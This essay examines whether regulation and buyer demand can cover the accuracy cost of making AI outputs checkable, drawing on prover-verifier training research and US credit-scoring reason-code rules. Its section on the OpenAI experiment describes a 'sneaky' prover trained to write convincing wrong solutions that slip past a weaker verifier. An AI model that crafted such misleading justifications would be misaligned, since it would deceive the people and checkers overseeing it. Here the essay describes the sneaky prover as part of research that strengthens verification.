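# Can regulation and customer demand for verifiable AI outputs pay the legibility cost?

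## What the legibility cost is and when a buyer would pay it

The legibility cost is the accuracy that an AI model loses when its developer trains it to give answers that people or weaker programs can check. Researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, measured it in 2024 on school arithmetic, and research papers call it the "legibility tax". It matters because businesses and public bodies use language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) for work in which a wrong answer does damage, so somebody has to catch the errors. Catching them takes little work if they are easy to spot, but if the training that makes them easy to spot also makes them more frequent, somebody has to bear the burden of the extra errors.

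Regulation or customer demand might cover the legibility cost. Legislators can make explanations or records a condition of sale, and customers can choose products whose answers they can check. Whether either pressure will change how developers build models depends on how large the cost is, whether it is avoidable, and how much a mistake hurts the customer.

### Legibility, explainability and auditability

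Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker system can use what accompanies an answer to tell whether it is correct. Explainability is the ability to say why a system gave an output, whether or not the output is correct. Auditability means keeping records that let an outsider reconstruct and examine what a system did.

A product can have any one of these three properties without the other two. Suppose a school wants to know whether its summer exams fit into five days without any pupil sitting two at once. A program that searches by a method nobody can follow, and keeps no records, might print a complete timetable. This answer is legible because a teacher can check that no pupil has a clash, even though no one can say why maths landed on Tuesday. A crude rule that prints "impossible" whenever there are more than forty exams, and also keeps no records, is only explainable, because knowing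 why it printed "impossible" doesn't help anyone tell whether a timetable exists. A neural network could print only yes or no but store every input, output and software version. An inspector could then replay the run years later and still not know why the network printed "no", or whether "no" was right.

Legibility and explainability are the easiest pair to mix up. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the OpenAI measurement, treats them as complementary. An explanation describes the model's reasoning, sound or unsound, and can be arbitrarily complicated. A legible answer lets the reader check the solution without considering how the model reached it.

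Other researchers use the word more loosely. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines legibility as whether a human can follow a model's written reasoning, and separately scores whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. A reader can easily follow an argument and still miss the false step in it, so the stricter sense is the useful one for a buyer worried about errors.

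### The OpenAI experiment

Kirchner and colleagues started with a model from the GPT-4 family and a set of grade-school word problems with known answers. They first trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its written solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right.

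To test how this affected readers, the team hired 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, giving them at most 45 seconds for each. The checkers had no calculator, scratch paper or internet access, and received no feedback on their accuracy. The team collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four people who did no better than chance. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

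The remedy was a training game between a prover, the model that produces an answer with its justification, and a verifier, the weaker model or program that judges whether the answer is correct. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover in two roles. The prover earned reward in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that it rated highly. Those incorrect solutions then went into the verifier's next round of training, so a trick that had worked once tended to stop working.

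One problem shows how the tricks changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution sets this up correctly but gives five times nine as 36. Two rounds later, a sneaky solution multiplies correctly but misreads the problem, calculating Shawna's age as three times five and her father's as 75. A tired checker would catch the bad multiplication but might well miss the misreading.

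The game has two formal goals, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same class could produce. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, if provers can be any function and the verifier commits to its strategy first, the game has an equilibrium exactly when both properties hold. Real networks only approximate this, and the proof does not guarantee that training will find the equilibrium. Both properties still matter to a buyer, who wants good answers accepted and bad ones rejected.

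After several rounds, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy for people to check as the starting model's and much more accurate. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. OpenAI says the legible method achieved half the gain of correctness-only training, which, combined with those figures, would put the starting model at around 40%.

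The legibility cost was 20 percentage points in one experiment on easy problems, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would be the same elsewhere. The most important comes from Kirchner and colleagues, who warn that their measured trade-off "may be overly pessimistic". They trained the model to make its working-out legible, but the model also uses that working-out to find the answer, so the training may have made the answer harder to find. They suggested that it might be better to leave the working-out alone and have a second model write it up.

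The result also depended on the verifier's size. With a verifier ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and produced weak provers that padded their solutions. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to check. The team could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. The method requires problems with known answers and a subject in which a written justification is meaningful. The paper's counterexample is recognizing a face, which people do easily but can hardly justify in words.

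Two other works suggest that the trade-off is not limited to one laboratory. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) examines models that write their reasoning as programs in Prolog, a logic language that a computer can run and a reader can inspect. Simple rewards based on running the program gave the highest accuracy, but the models achieved it by reasoning in ordinary prose and adding very little code. Richer rewards moved more of the reasoning into the code, where the extra structure created new ways to make errors. The paper calls this a trade-off between accuracy and auditability, though the reader mostly loses legibility.

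The other case is smaller but commercially more interesting, because it involves a model that a company released. The Chinese developer DeepSeek found that its model mixed languages while reasoning, and added a reward for sticking to one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a test on a smaller model, in which the reward left maths performance roughly unchanged and slightly lowered the coding score. DeepSeek justified the reward on the grounds that people prefer the more readable output. Readability is a weaker property than checkability, but DeepSeek did give up a little performance for the reader's convenience.

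### Rewriting a finished answer

Kim and Lee, at KAIST, took up the suggestion of a second model. They trained one model, the solver, only to get answers right, and then froze it. A second model, which they call a translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's final answer. It too has a sneaky twin, which is trained to write a convincing case for a wrong answer and receives the true answer so that it can avoid it.

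This changes what checkability means. In the OpenAI formulation, a perfectly checkable prover must also always be correct. Kim and Lee sensibly drop that requirement, since a model can be wrong on some problems and still give excellent proofs on the ones it gets right. They prove a similar equilibrium result for the new game. At equilibrium, the translator keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts the rewritten solution if and only if that answer is correct.

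The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly, and the rewritten solutions were correct on 56.9%, a difference of about one problem. Kim and Lee's reproduction of the ordinary prover-verifier method scored 22.3%. Taken at face value, these results mean that the separate rewriter eliminates the legibility cost.

The 35-point gap is weaker evidence than it seems, though. The models were small and old (a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for solving and rewriting, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 for checking), and the untrained base model scored only 9.6%. Kim and Lee also point out that their version of the ordinary method had no room to reason before writing its proof. That could be another main cause of its poor score, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with separating the two jobs.

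More seriously, they ran no test with human checkers, so they showed that rewriting preserves the answer but not that it helps anyone catch a wrong one. One of their own samples is worrying. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. Before training, the rewriter works out 126 for the second day, adds 42, and gets 168. After eight rounds, the rewritten solution is much shorter. It works out 126 and then states the answer, 168, without showing the addition, which is the step the untrained solver had left out when it gave 126 as its answer. A person could fill that gap in a second or two, but a missing step in a long legal or engineering argument would be more serious.

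Still, the design is promising, because it turns a loss of accuracy into something much easier to buy, namely the running of another model.

### Paying in computing instead of accuracy

A way of pricing that exchange already existed. Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI experiment, had set it out two years earlier. An alignment tax is any extra cost of making an AI system behave as people intend, and Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, splits it into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. For lost performance he proposed a measure in computing. If the better-behaved model needs T% more computing at the time of use to get back to the score of its unconstrained rival, the tax is T%. A model that must always produce two attempts and keep the better one carries a tax of 100%. (Leike's other example, four attempts on a tenth of all tasks, comes out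 in his arithmetic at 40%. Only three of those four attempts are extra, so 30% would be more consistent.)

The OpenAI result can be put on this scale by estimating how many attempts would recover the lost 20 points. If a model is right 60% of the time, its attempts are independent, and something can always pick out the correct one, then two attempts succeed 84% of the time, since both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4. That would more than recover the loss, for a tax of 100%. These assumptions are too generous, because in the OpenAI experiment about a third of the problems in each round produced either all correct or all incorrect solutions across 128 attempts. The true tax is probably higher than 100%, and repetition would not help at all on problems the model always gets wrong.

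Leike argued that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who can easily switch suppliers will leave one that costs 10% more. He was referring to companies that sell general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents, and he thought switching was especially easy for customers who use these models through a programming interface. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter safety restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He conceded that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

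He made an exception for universal standards that someone enforces. If every seller must bear the same cost, no seller loses customers to a rival that avoids it. Regulation could impose such a standard, but a rule that binds only one supplier, or that nobody enforces, would not solve the competitive problem.

The same essay also describes taxes that are negative because customers prefer the resulting model. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, over raw models of similar size. On average, evaluators significantly preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the raw 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Standard benchmarks had missed most of what made InstructGPT useful. If checkable answers are also useful in ways that benchmarks miss, a model that scores worse on a benchmark could still sell better.

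The falling price of AI complicates the 10% claim. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. At that rate, it takes a little over three months of falling prices to offset a doubling of cost, and about two weeks to offset a 10% increase. Costs fall 66% a quarter when models first reach a score and 32% a quarter two years later, so offsetting a doubling can take from about two months to more than five.

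The legibility cost will not disappear as computing gets cheaper, because competitors' costs fall too. A company that doubles its computing to make answers checkable will pay a small fraction of today's price next year, but still twice what its competitor pays. Falling prices only shorten the wait until a checkable model is as cheap as an uncheckable one is today.

They do shrink the gap in money. According to Epoch AI's figures, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, so doubling the price would add only another four hundredths. A human checker on an assumed wage of $30 an hour costs about 37 cents for 45 seconds. If a person reads every answer, saving one second of their time is worth far more than the extra computing, and Leike's 10% looks much less worrying. His worry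 still applies to customers who run models in bulk without human checking, and to long tasks where computing is the main expense.

The 13-fold figure may also overstate how fast prices are falling. Epoch AI cautions against reading its numbers as exact, and Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall using another method. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. Zhu's index tracks list prices per token (the unit of text suppliers charge for) across the whole range of models on sale, adjusted for capability. It fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, falling prices would take about 16 months to offset a doubling of cost. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell at all, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier and cannot test Epoch AI's estimate.

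### When the buyer comes out ahead

None of this settles what a checkable answer is worth to the person buying it. A simple formula helps. Let p be the model's accuracy, V the value of a right answer, d the share of wrong answers that the checker catches, L the loss from accepting a wrong one, and c the cost of checking. Assume that the checker never rejects a right answer, and that a wrong answer, once caught, is worth nothing and does no harm. An answer is then worth, on average,

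pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c.

The middle term, which is the important one, is the chance that the model is wrong times the chance that nobody notices times the damage.

In this example, the accuracies match the OpenAI experiment and the other numbers are made up. A right answer is worth 100, and an uncaught error costs the buyer L. An opaque model is right 80% of the time, its checker catches half the errors, and checking costs 10. Each answer is worth 80 − (0.2 × 0.5)L − 10 on average, or 70 − 0.1L. A legible model is right 60% of the time, its checker catches 90% of the errors, and checking costs 4. Each of its answers is worth 60 − (0.4 × 0.1)L − 4 on average, or 56 − 0.04L.

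When mistakes are harmless, the opaque model is worth 14 more than the legible one. The two are worth the same when 0.06L equals 14, which puts L, the loss from an undetected error, at about 233. So the buyer should accept 20 points less accuracy once an undetected error costs more than about two and a third times what a right answer earns. Above a loss of 700, the opaque model has negative value, while the legible one is worth having up to 1,400. Between those two losses, a buyer would want AI for the task only if its answers can be checked.

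| Model | Worth of an answer | If L = 100 | If L = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque (p = 0.8, d = 0.5, c = 10) | 70 − 0.1L | 60 | 20 |
| Legible (p = 0.6, d = 0.9, c = 4) | 56 − 0.04L | 52 | 36 |
| Solver with rewriter (p = 0.8, d = 0.9, c = 4) | 76 − 0.02L | 74 | 66 |

The result in this example depends on how many mistakes the checker catches. The legible model makes twice as many mistakes as the opaque one, so its checker must catch more than three quarters of them for fewer to get through. Below that rate, no loss from a mistake is large enough to justify the switch, and higher stakes make the legible model a worse choice. A buyer who does not check outputs gets a less accurate model and no benefit from its legibility.

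The comparison also depends on the assumption about right answers. If the opaque model's solutions are so hard to follow that checkers reject a tenth of its correct answers, its value drops to 62 − 0.1L, and the legible model is the better choice when the loss L is 100 or more.

d and c are the quantities we know least about. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) notes that evaluating a model's output can be mentally demanding, and that there has been very little research on why and how ordinary users do it. Explanations also don't always raise d. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people verify AI-generated answers against a source document. Compared with giving people the document alone, adding explanations written by a language model made them faster, but also made them rely more on the answers and so worse at noticing wrong ones.

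In the formula, that lowers both c and d. Suppose such an explanation cuts the opaque model's checking cost from 10 to 4 and the share of errors caught from 50% to 30%. The answer is then worth 76 − 0.14L, which is more than the plain opaque model's answer is worth only if the loss L is below 150. When the loss is larger, the buyer would do better without the explanation but may well like it anyway, because the time saved is visible right away and the missed errors are not.

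If adding the rewriter does what Kim and Lee hope, accuracy stays at 80% and the output is as easy to check as the legible model's. Each answer is then worth 76 − 0.02L, which beats the opaque model by at least 6 and the legible one by at least 20, whatever the size of the loss. The cost of running the rewriter has to be subtracted, but the opaque model would not win at any level of loss unless that cost reached 6 per answer. Customers who want checkable answers would then pay only for some extra computing and would not have to accept a less accurate model.

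The result depends on d, the share of errors that checkers catch. If the rewritten answers are quicker to read but their errors are as hard to spot as in the originals, so that checkers still catch only half, the worth is 76 − 0.1L. This still beats the opaque model because checking takes less time, but when the loss L exceeds about 333, the less accurate legible model is worth more. The lack of a human test in Kim and Lee's paper is therefore an important gap.

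Where the law bars opaque systems from a market, a seller with a compliant system gains access to it, and the value of that access doesn't depend on how often the buyer catches an error. At a loss of 50, the opaque model in the example is worth 65 per answer and the legible one 54. For a seller serving 1,000 such answers in unregulated markets, access to a regulated one would have to be worth more than 11,000 to justify selling the legible model everywhere. The seller could also build two versions, and would then compare the value of access with the cost of the second version. A large enough market could justify almost any loss of accuracy. But the seller will look for the cheapest way to satisfy the law, and if a document or a log is enough, the seller can add one to the opaque model and gain the same access.

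### Four questions for each case

So wherever a law or a customer appears to demand checkable AI, we need to ask who or what the output must satisfy. It may be a regulator, a purchasing officer, a professional who will be blamed for errors, or a computer program. These checkers differ greatly in time and skill, and the OpenAI experiment suggests that an answer fitted to one may not suit another.

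Demands for verifiable AI outputs differ in what satisfies them. Some require a record. Some require a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards without changing the model. Others may require built-in interpretability, a restriction that makes the model's workings readable, such as a rule that more missed payments can never lower a borrower's estimated risk. The strictest require an answer whose correctness the recipient can establish directly, as with a formal proof that a computer checks line by line. Only such an answer is legible in the full sense, though the other forms may help someone check an output.

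Making a system checkable may also reduce its accuracy. A fair comparison sets the checkable system against the best opaque alternative for the same task, and counts computing and checking time as well as accuracy.

The last question is whether the model's design changed. A supplier can respond to demand by altering the training reward or restricting the model's form. It can also add packaging (links, summaries and paperwork) to a model it would have built anyway. The rewriter is a borderline case, because the developer leaves the solver unchanged but trains a second model solely to make answers checkable. It counts as a design change if the training aimed to help a checker catch errors, and as packaging if the training aimed only to produce text that reads well.

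## Credit scoring, where lenders must give reasons for a refusal

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used neural networks. Credit scoring is therefore a good place to look for evidence of whether laws change how companies build models. Accuracy is also easier to measure in lending than in most fields, because lenders eventually find out which borrowers repaid.

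### What the law requires

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and extended it in 1976 to race, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, has been responsible for them since 2011. Congress wanted refused applicants to learn where their credit fell short and to have a chance to correct any wrong information behind the refusal.

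A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. Section 1002.9(b) of Regulation B requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to include the principal reasons. The lender can't meet this requirement by citing only its internal standards or by telling applicants only that their score was too low.

The official commentary on these rules, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to list it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

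A lender giving reasons for a refusal doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". EU courts have required more explanation than this for credit scores. The lender also doesn't have to show that the refusal was right.

Reason codes, the short list of factors a lender gives for a refusal, are a kind of explainability, but they are only legible to a limited extent. An applicant can use them to catch a wrong input, such as a missed payment that belongs to somebody else, but not to tell whether the lender judged the risk correctly. Nobody can check that judgment directly for a refused applicant, because the lender never made the loan that would have tested it.

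### How a scorecard produces reasons

Reason codes are easy to produce from a scorecard, the traditional tool for deciding on credit. A scorecard is a table that gives points for each fact about an applicant. The lender adds up the points and approves anyone who reaches the pass mark.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on four factors and approves those with at least 120 points out of 180 (these numbers and the ones below are invented). One applicant has missed a payment, uses 80% of her card limit, opened her oldest account two years ago and has recently applied for credit twice. She gets 70 points, so the lender refuses her.

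| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Average of applicants who just pass | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 35 | 60 | 55 | 46 |
| Share of card limit in use | 10 | 50 | 28 | 34 |
| Age of oldest account | 5 | 40 | 15 | 24 |
| Recent applications | 20 | 30 | 24 | 22 |
| Total | 70 | 180 | 122 | 126 |

To find the reasons, the lender compares her points with a reference and ranks the gaps. The industry's standard reference is the maximum points for each factor, according to *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, by McBurnett, Turner and colleagues at the credit bureau Equifax. She is 40 points below the maximum on card use, 35 on the age of her oldest account, 25 on missed payments and 10 on recent applications, so the lender would list the factors in that order.

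The CFPB's commentary describes two other acceptable references, the average for all applicants and the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Measured against all applicants, her gaps are 24 for card use, 19 for account age, 11 for missed payments and 2 for applications, so the order stays the same. Measured against applicants who just pass, missed payments come first at 20, then card use at 18 and account age at 10. Missed payments come first because, in this example, people who just pass tend to be young borrowers with clean records.

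A lender that gives only two reasons would therefore mention the missed payment under one accepted reference and omit it under the other. So even a scorecard simple enough to calculate by hand has no single correct set of reasons for a refusal.

She also can't learn from the list what would have changed the decision. She is 50 points short, and if she cut her card use enough to earn the maximum points for it, she would gain only 40, so the lender would still refuse her.

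### Equifax's constrained neural network

This method works because every factor on a scorecard adds its points separately. A neural network mixes the inputs together in many hidden units, so how much one input adds to the score can depend on the rest of the applicant's file, and an input that raises one person's score may lower another's.

Equifax responded with a monotonicity constraint, a rule that the score may move in only one direction as a given input rises. Turner and McBurnett presented the method at a credit-scoring conference in Edinburgh in August 2015. Equifax launched it as NeuroDecision on 26 March 2018, and announced on 11 December 2018 that it had received US patent 10,133,980.

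The problem is easiest to see in a network with one layer of hidden units. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, vⱼ the weight from that unit to the score, and sⱼ the slope of the unit's response, which is positive but differs from one applicant to the next. A small increase in input i then changes the score at the rate

Σⱼ vⱼ sⱼ wᵢⱼ.

If some of the products vⱼwᵢⱼ are positive and others negative, the sum may be positive for one applicant and negative for another. One way to prevent this is to give all of an input's products the same sign. McBurnett and Turner's team describe NeuroDecision as constraining the combined effect of each input along all its paths to match the direction that analysts found in the data beforehand. They check the sign for every consumer in the sample and across the input's whole range.

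With this constraint, the best value of every input lies at one end of its range, so the developer can work out the maximum score and the ranking method from the scorecard works again. In an unconstrained network, the best value may be somewhere in the middle.

McBurnett and colleagues trained a constrained and an unconstrained network on subprime car loan data, using the same 56 inputs and a sample of 200,000 consumers. In the unconstrained network, owing more in overdue payments raised the score. They attribute this to overlap between the inputs, which lets a network give one input the wrong sign and compensate with another.

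They also found that 99.79% of the unconstrained network's reason codes differed from NeuroDecision's. This is weaker evidence against the unconstrained network than it seems, because the comparison treats NeuroDecision's list as correct and counts differences in order as well as content. Two accepted methods can produce different orders from the same scorecard.

Equifax thought the law caused this change in design. In its launch announcement, Equifax (2018) called explaining the basis for an outcome a "necessary regulatory requirement" and the fundamental challenge in using neural networks for credit. In the patent announcement, Equifax (2018) quoted its chief compliance officer, Kim Oliver, as saying that the company had met frequently with regulators while developing the technology, but didn't name them.

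Press releases are weak evidence of motive, but the technical paper is consistent with their account. The constraint restricts the network itself, and its stated purpose is to produce usable reason codes, so it is a change to the model's design rather than documentation added to a finished model. The claims that NeuroDecision was the first system of its kind and improved accuracy come from Equifax itself. Equifax also reported using the technology for car loans, mortgages, communications and utilities, but gave no figures for how many decisions depended on it.

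The law didn't strictly require this design, though. Equifax says the same model must produce both the score and the reasons. The CFPB's commentary requires accurate reasons but accepts various methods of selecting them, which allows a lender to build any model and explain it afterwards.

### Explaining an unconstrained model with SHAP

The best-known way to do that is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It adapts the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In credit scoring, the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score.

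Suppose a model gives a score of 700 to a borrower with no missed payments and low card use. A missed payment alone would lower the score to 660, high card use alone would lower it to 680, and the two together would lower it to 600. The missed payment lowers the score by 40 points if we add it first and by 80 if we add it after the high card use. SHAP uses the average, 60. High card use lowers the score by 20 points if we add it first and by 60 if we add it second, for an average of 40. The two averages add up to the full 100-point drop from 700 to 600.

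With n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and f(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The factorials count the orders in which the inputs could arrive. With 30 inputs, there are more than 500 million such sets for each input, so software needs shortcuts.

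SHAP can mislead in several ways, starting with the choice of reference. McBurnett and colleagues give the example of an applicant who scores 600 when the average is 675 and the maximum is 850. If the lender uses the average as the reference, some inputs will probably get positive shares and others negative ones. Together, the shares explain why the applicant differs from a typical person, but not why the lender refused the loan. Using the best value of every input as the reference solves this, if the model has a sensible best value for each.

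Overlapping inputs can also distort the reasons a lender gives. Suppose late payment lowers an applicant's score by 60 points and high card use lowers it by 25. If the model contains three nearly identical measures of lateness and relies on them equally, each accounts for only 20 points, and card use becomes the top reason. This can also happen on a scorecard, but a machine-learning model often has many more inputs. Overlap also means that SHAP has to evaluate some combinations of inputs that match no real applicant, such as a person with five overdue accounts who has never been late.

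The most serious failure comes from the model. In one of Equifax's examples, the top reason SHAP produced for the unconstrained network was that the consumer still owed 98% of the original amount on instalment loans. But in that network, owing more raised the score. If the lender gave "proportion of loan balance outstanding" as a reason, the consumer would naturally pay down the loan, and the score would get worse. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to state whether a factor raised or lowered the score, so nothing in the letter would reveal the problem.

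McBurnett and colleagues found a similar fault in a model they built of personal loans from a European lender. The model, built with XGBoost, a popular program that adds together many small decision trees, gave better scores to consumers whose loan payments took a larger share of their income.

In both cases, SHAP gave an accurate account of a model that behaved badly. When the Equifax team applied SHAP to NeuroDecision, with the best value of each input as the reference, it gave sensible reasons that corresponded to points below the maximum. They conclude that how a developer builds a model matters more than how somebody explains it. I think the evidence supports them, although it comes from a company selling a particular way of building models. A lender can also constrain a model and then use SHAP to extract the reasons.

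A lender might still prefer SHAP on an unconstrained model. It can keep whichever model predicts best, and it doesn't have to choose a direction for each of 80 inputs, some of which may not have one. SHAP also requires only the ability to run the model, which helps the many lenders that bought their model from somebody else. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK financial firms in 2024, and 46% reported that they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% reported that they understood it completely.

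SHAP also works better than explaining a complicated model with a simple stand-in. McBurnett and colleagues tried this with a logistic regression, the standard statistical model behind scorecards, using the same 30 inputs as a NeuroDecision model. Among consumers NeuroDecision scored at 400, the stand-in's scores ran from 348 to 563, and its reason codes differed from NeuroDecision's in content or order for 95% of consumers. They concede that a more elaborate stand-in might match NeuroDecision more closely. SHAP avoids this mismatch because it works on the model that made the decision.

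### What the constraint costs

Some researchers think lenders shouldn't need after-the-fact explanations. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, ran an Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, in which entrants predicted defaults on home-equity credit lines and explained their predictions. A Duke University team that included the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin submitted a model that people could read directly, and FICO gave it a special award. Rudin has since argued that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. How much accuracy lenders would lose depends on the restriction placed on the model, and there are now good measurements for monotonicity.

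The usual measure of a credit-scoring model is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared constrained and unconstrained models on five public datasets, using the XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost libraries. Each pair of models had the same training data, test data and range of possible settings. The table gives the average loss across the libraries. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so a higher score is worse.

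| Dataset | Training records | Constrained inputs | Loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The largest AUC loss for any single library was 2.9%, on the Polish data. On the two biggest datasets, the loss was typically under 0.2% and sometimes indistinguishable from zero. CatBoost did slightly better with the constraint on the German data, but with only 300 test records this could easily be chance.

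These percentages slightly understate the loss, because even guessing gets an AUC of 0.5. For a model with an AUC of 0.75, a 1% loss is 0.0075, or 3% of its advantage over guessing, which is still small.

Koklev suggests that constraints reduce predictive performance only slightly when data is plentiful, but reduce it a lot when many inputs are constrained and data is limited. The Polish dataset of company accounts fits this well. At a failure rate of 4.7%, its training records include only about 350 bankruptcies, and the model has 41 constraints. But five datasets can't separate the effect of data size from that of the number of constraints very cleanly, because the largest dataset, Lending Club, also had the fewest constraints.

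The number of constrained inputs matters for reason codes because a refusal letter can cite an unconstrained input that moves the score in the wrong direction. Koklev left five of Lending Club's eight inputs unconstrained, while Equifax's NeuroDecision constrains all of its inputs. The 0.1% loss therefore comes from a model with weaker safeguards than the one Equifax sells.

In Equifax's own comparisons, XGBoost had a Gini coefficient of 0.424 on the European personal loans and NeuroDecision had 0.421. The Gini coefficient is twice the AUC minus one, so NeuroDecision's AUC was about 0.2% lower, at 0.7105 compared with 0.712. NeuroDecision also used fewer inputs, 30 compared with XGBoost's 80.

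A test in Spain was less flattering. Equifax used three years of data on consumer loans from Sabadell, a large Spanish bank, in a government testing programme under the supervision of the Bank of Spain. It finished the project in March 2022. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) gives each model's improvement in predictive power over logistic regression, measured on loans from a later period:

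| Model | Improvement over logistic regression |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 3.5% |
| XGBoost with monotonicity constraints | 2.6% |
| NeuroDecision | 2.0% |
| Unconstrained neural network | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 1.3% |

Constrained XGBoost kept about three quarters of the unconstrained version's gain, and NeuroDecision kept a little over half. The constraint did not make the neural network less accurate, but a lender choosing the most accurate opaque model would have chosen XGBoost.

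Equifax's boldest claim is that unconstrained neural networks always do worse than NeuroDecision on later data because they learn noise from the past. On the Spanish loans, the margin was a tenth of a percentage point. The claim doesn't hold for tree-based models. Unconstrained XGBoost did better on the later Spanish loans, and when Koklev trained models on Lending Club loans up to 2015 and tested them on loans from 2017 and 2018, the constraint made almost no difference.

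The constraint is a drawback compared with using an unconstrained model. But a lender that considers unconstrained models too risky legally would otherwise use logistic regression, and the constrained models are an improvement on that. Equifax estimated that NeuroDecision would have cut the share of applicants refused by 25% while keeping risk within the bank's limits. If a real lender achieved anything close to that, the extra business could easily outweigh the lost accuracy, so the constrained model would be the better choice under the break-even formula even if nobody checked any refusals.

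AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers, so it can miss distortions in the estimated probability of default, which lenders also use to set interest rates. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (2025) found that monotonicity constraints pushed everyone's estimated probability towards the average. Suppose a constraint changes three borrowers' estimated risks from 2%, 10% and 30% to 4%, 10% and 25%. Their order stays the same, so the AUC does too. But the safest borrower now looks twice as risky and may be charged a higher interest rate, while the riskiest may be charged a lower one.

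Constraints can also greatly reduce a model's performance if the developer gets the direction wrong. When Koklev deliberately reversed them in XGBoost, the average loss of AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and the loss on the Give Me Some Credit dataset rose from 0.2% to 21.2%. Lenders have decades of experience with missed payments and debt, so they are unlikely to make this mistake with familiar inputs. With newer kinds of data, they may not know the right direction.

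The loss is still tiny beside the 20 points that OpenAI's model lost on school arithmetic, but the constraint lets people verify much less. A bank examiner can verify that more missed payments never improve a score, which rules out one class of error. Nobody can use the constraint to check whether a particular refusal was correct.

### Will the demand last?

Federal regulators have pulled back since 2025. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders had to give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from the CFPB's sample form when it wasn't the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025.

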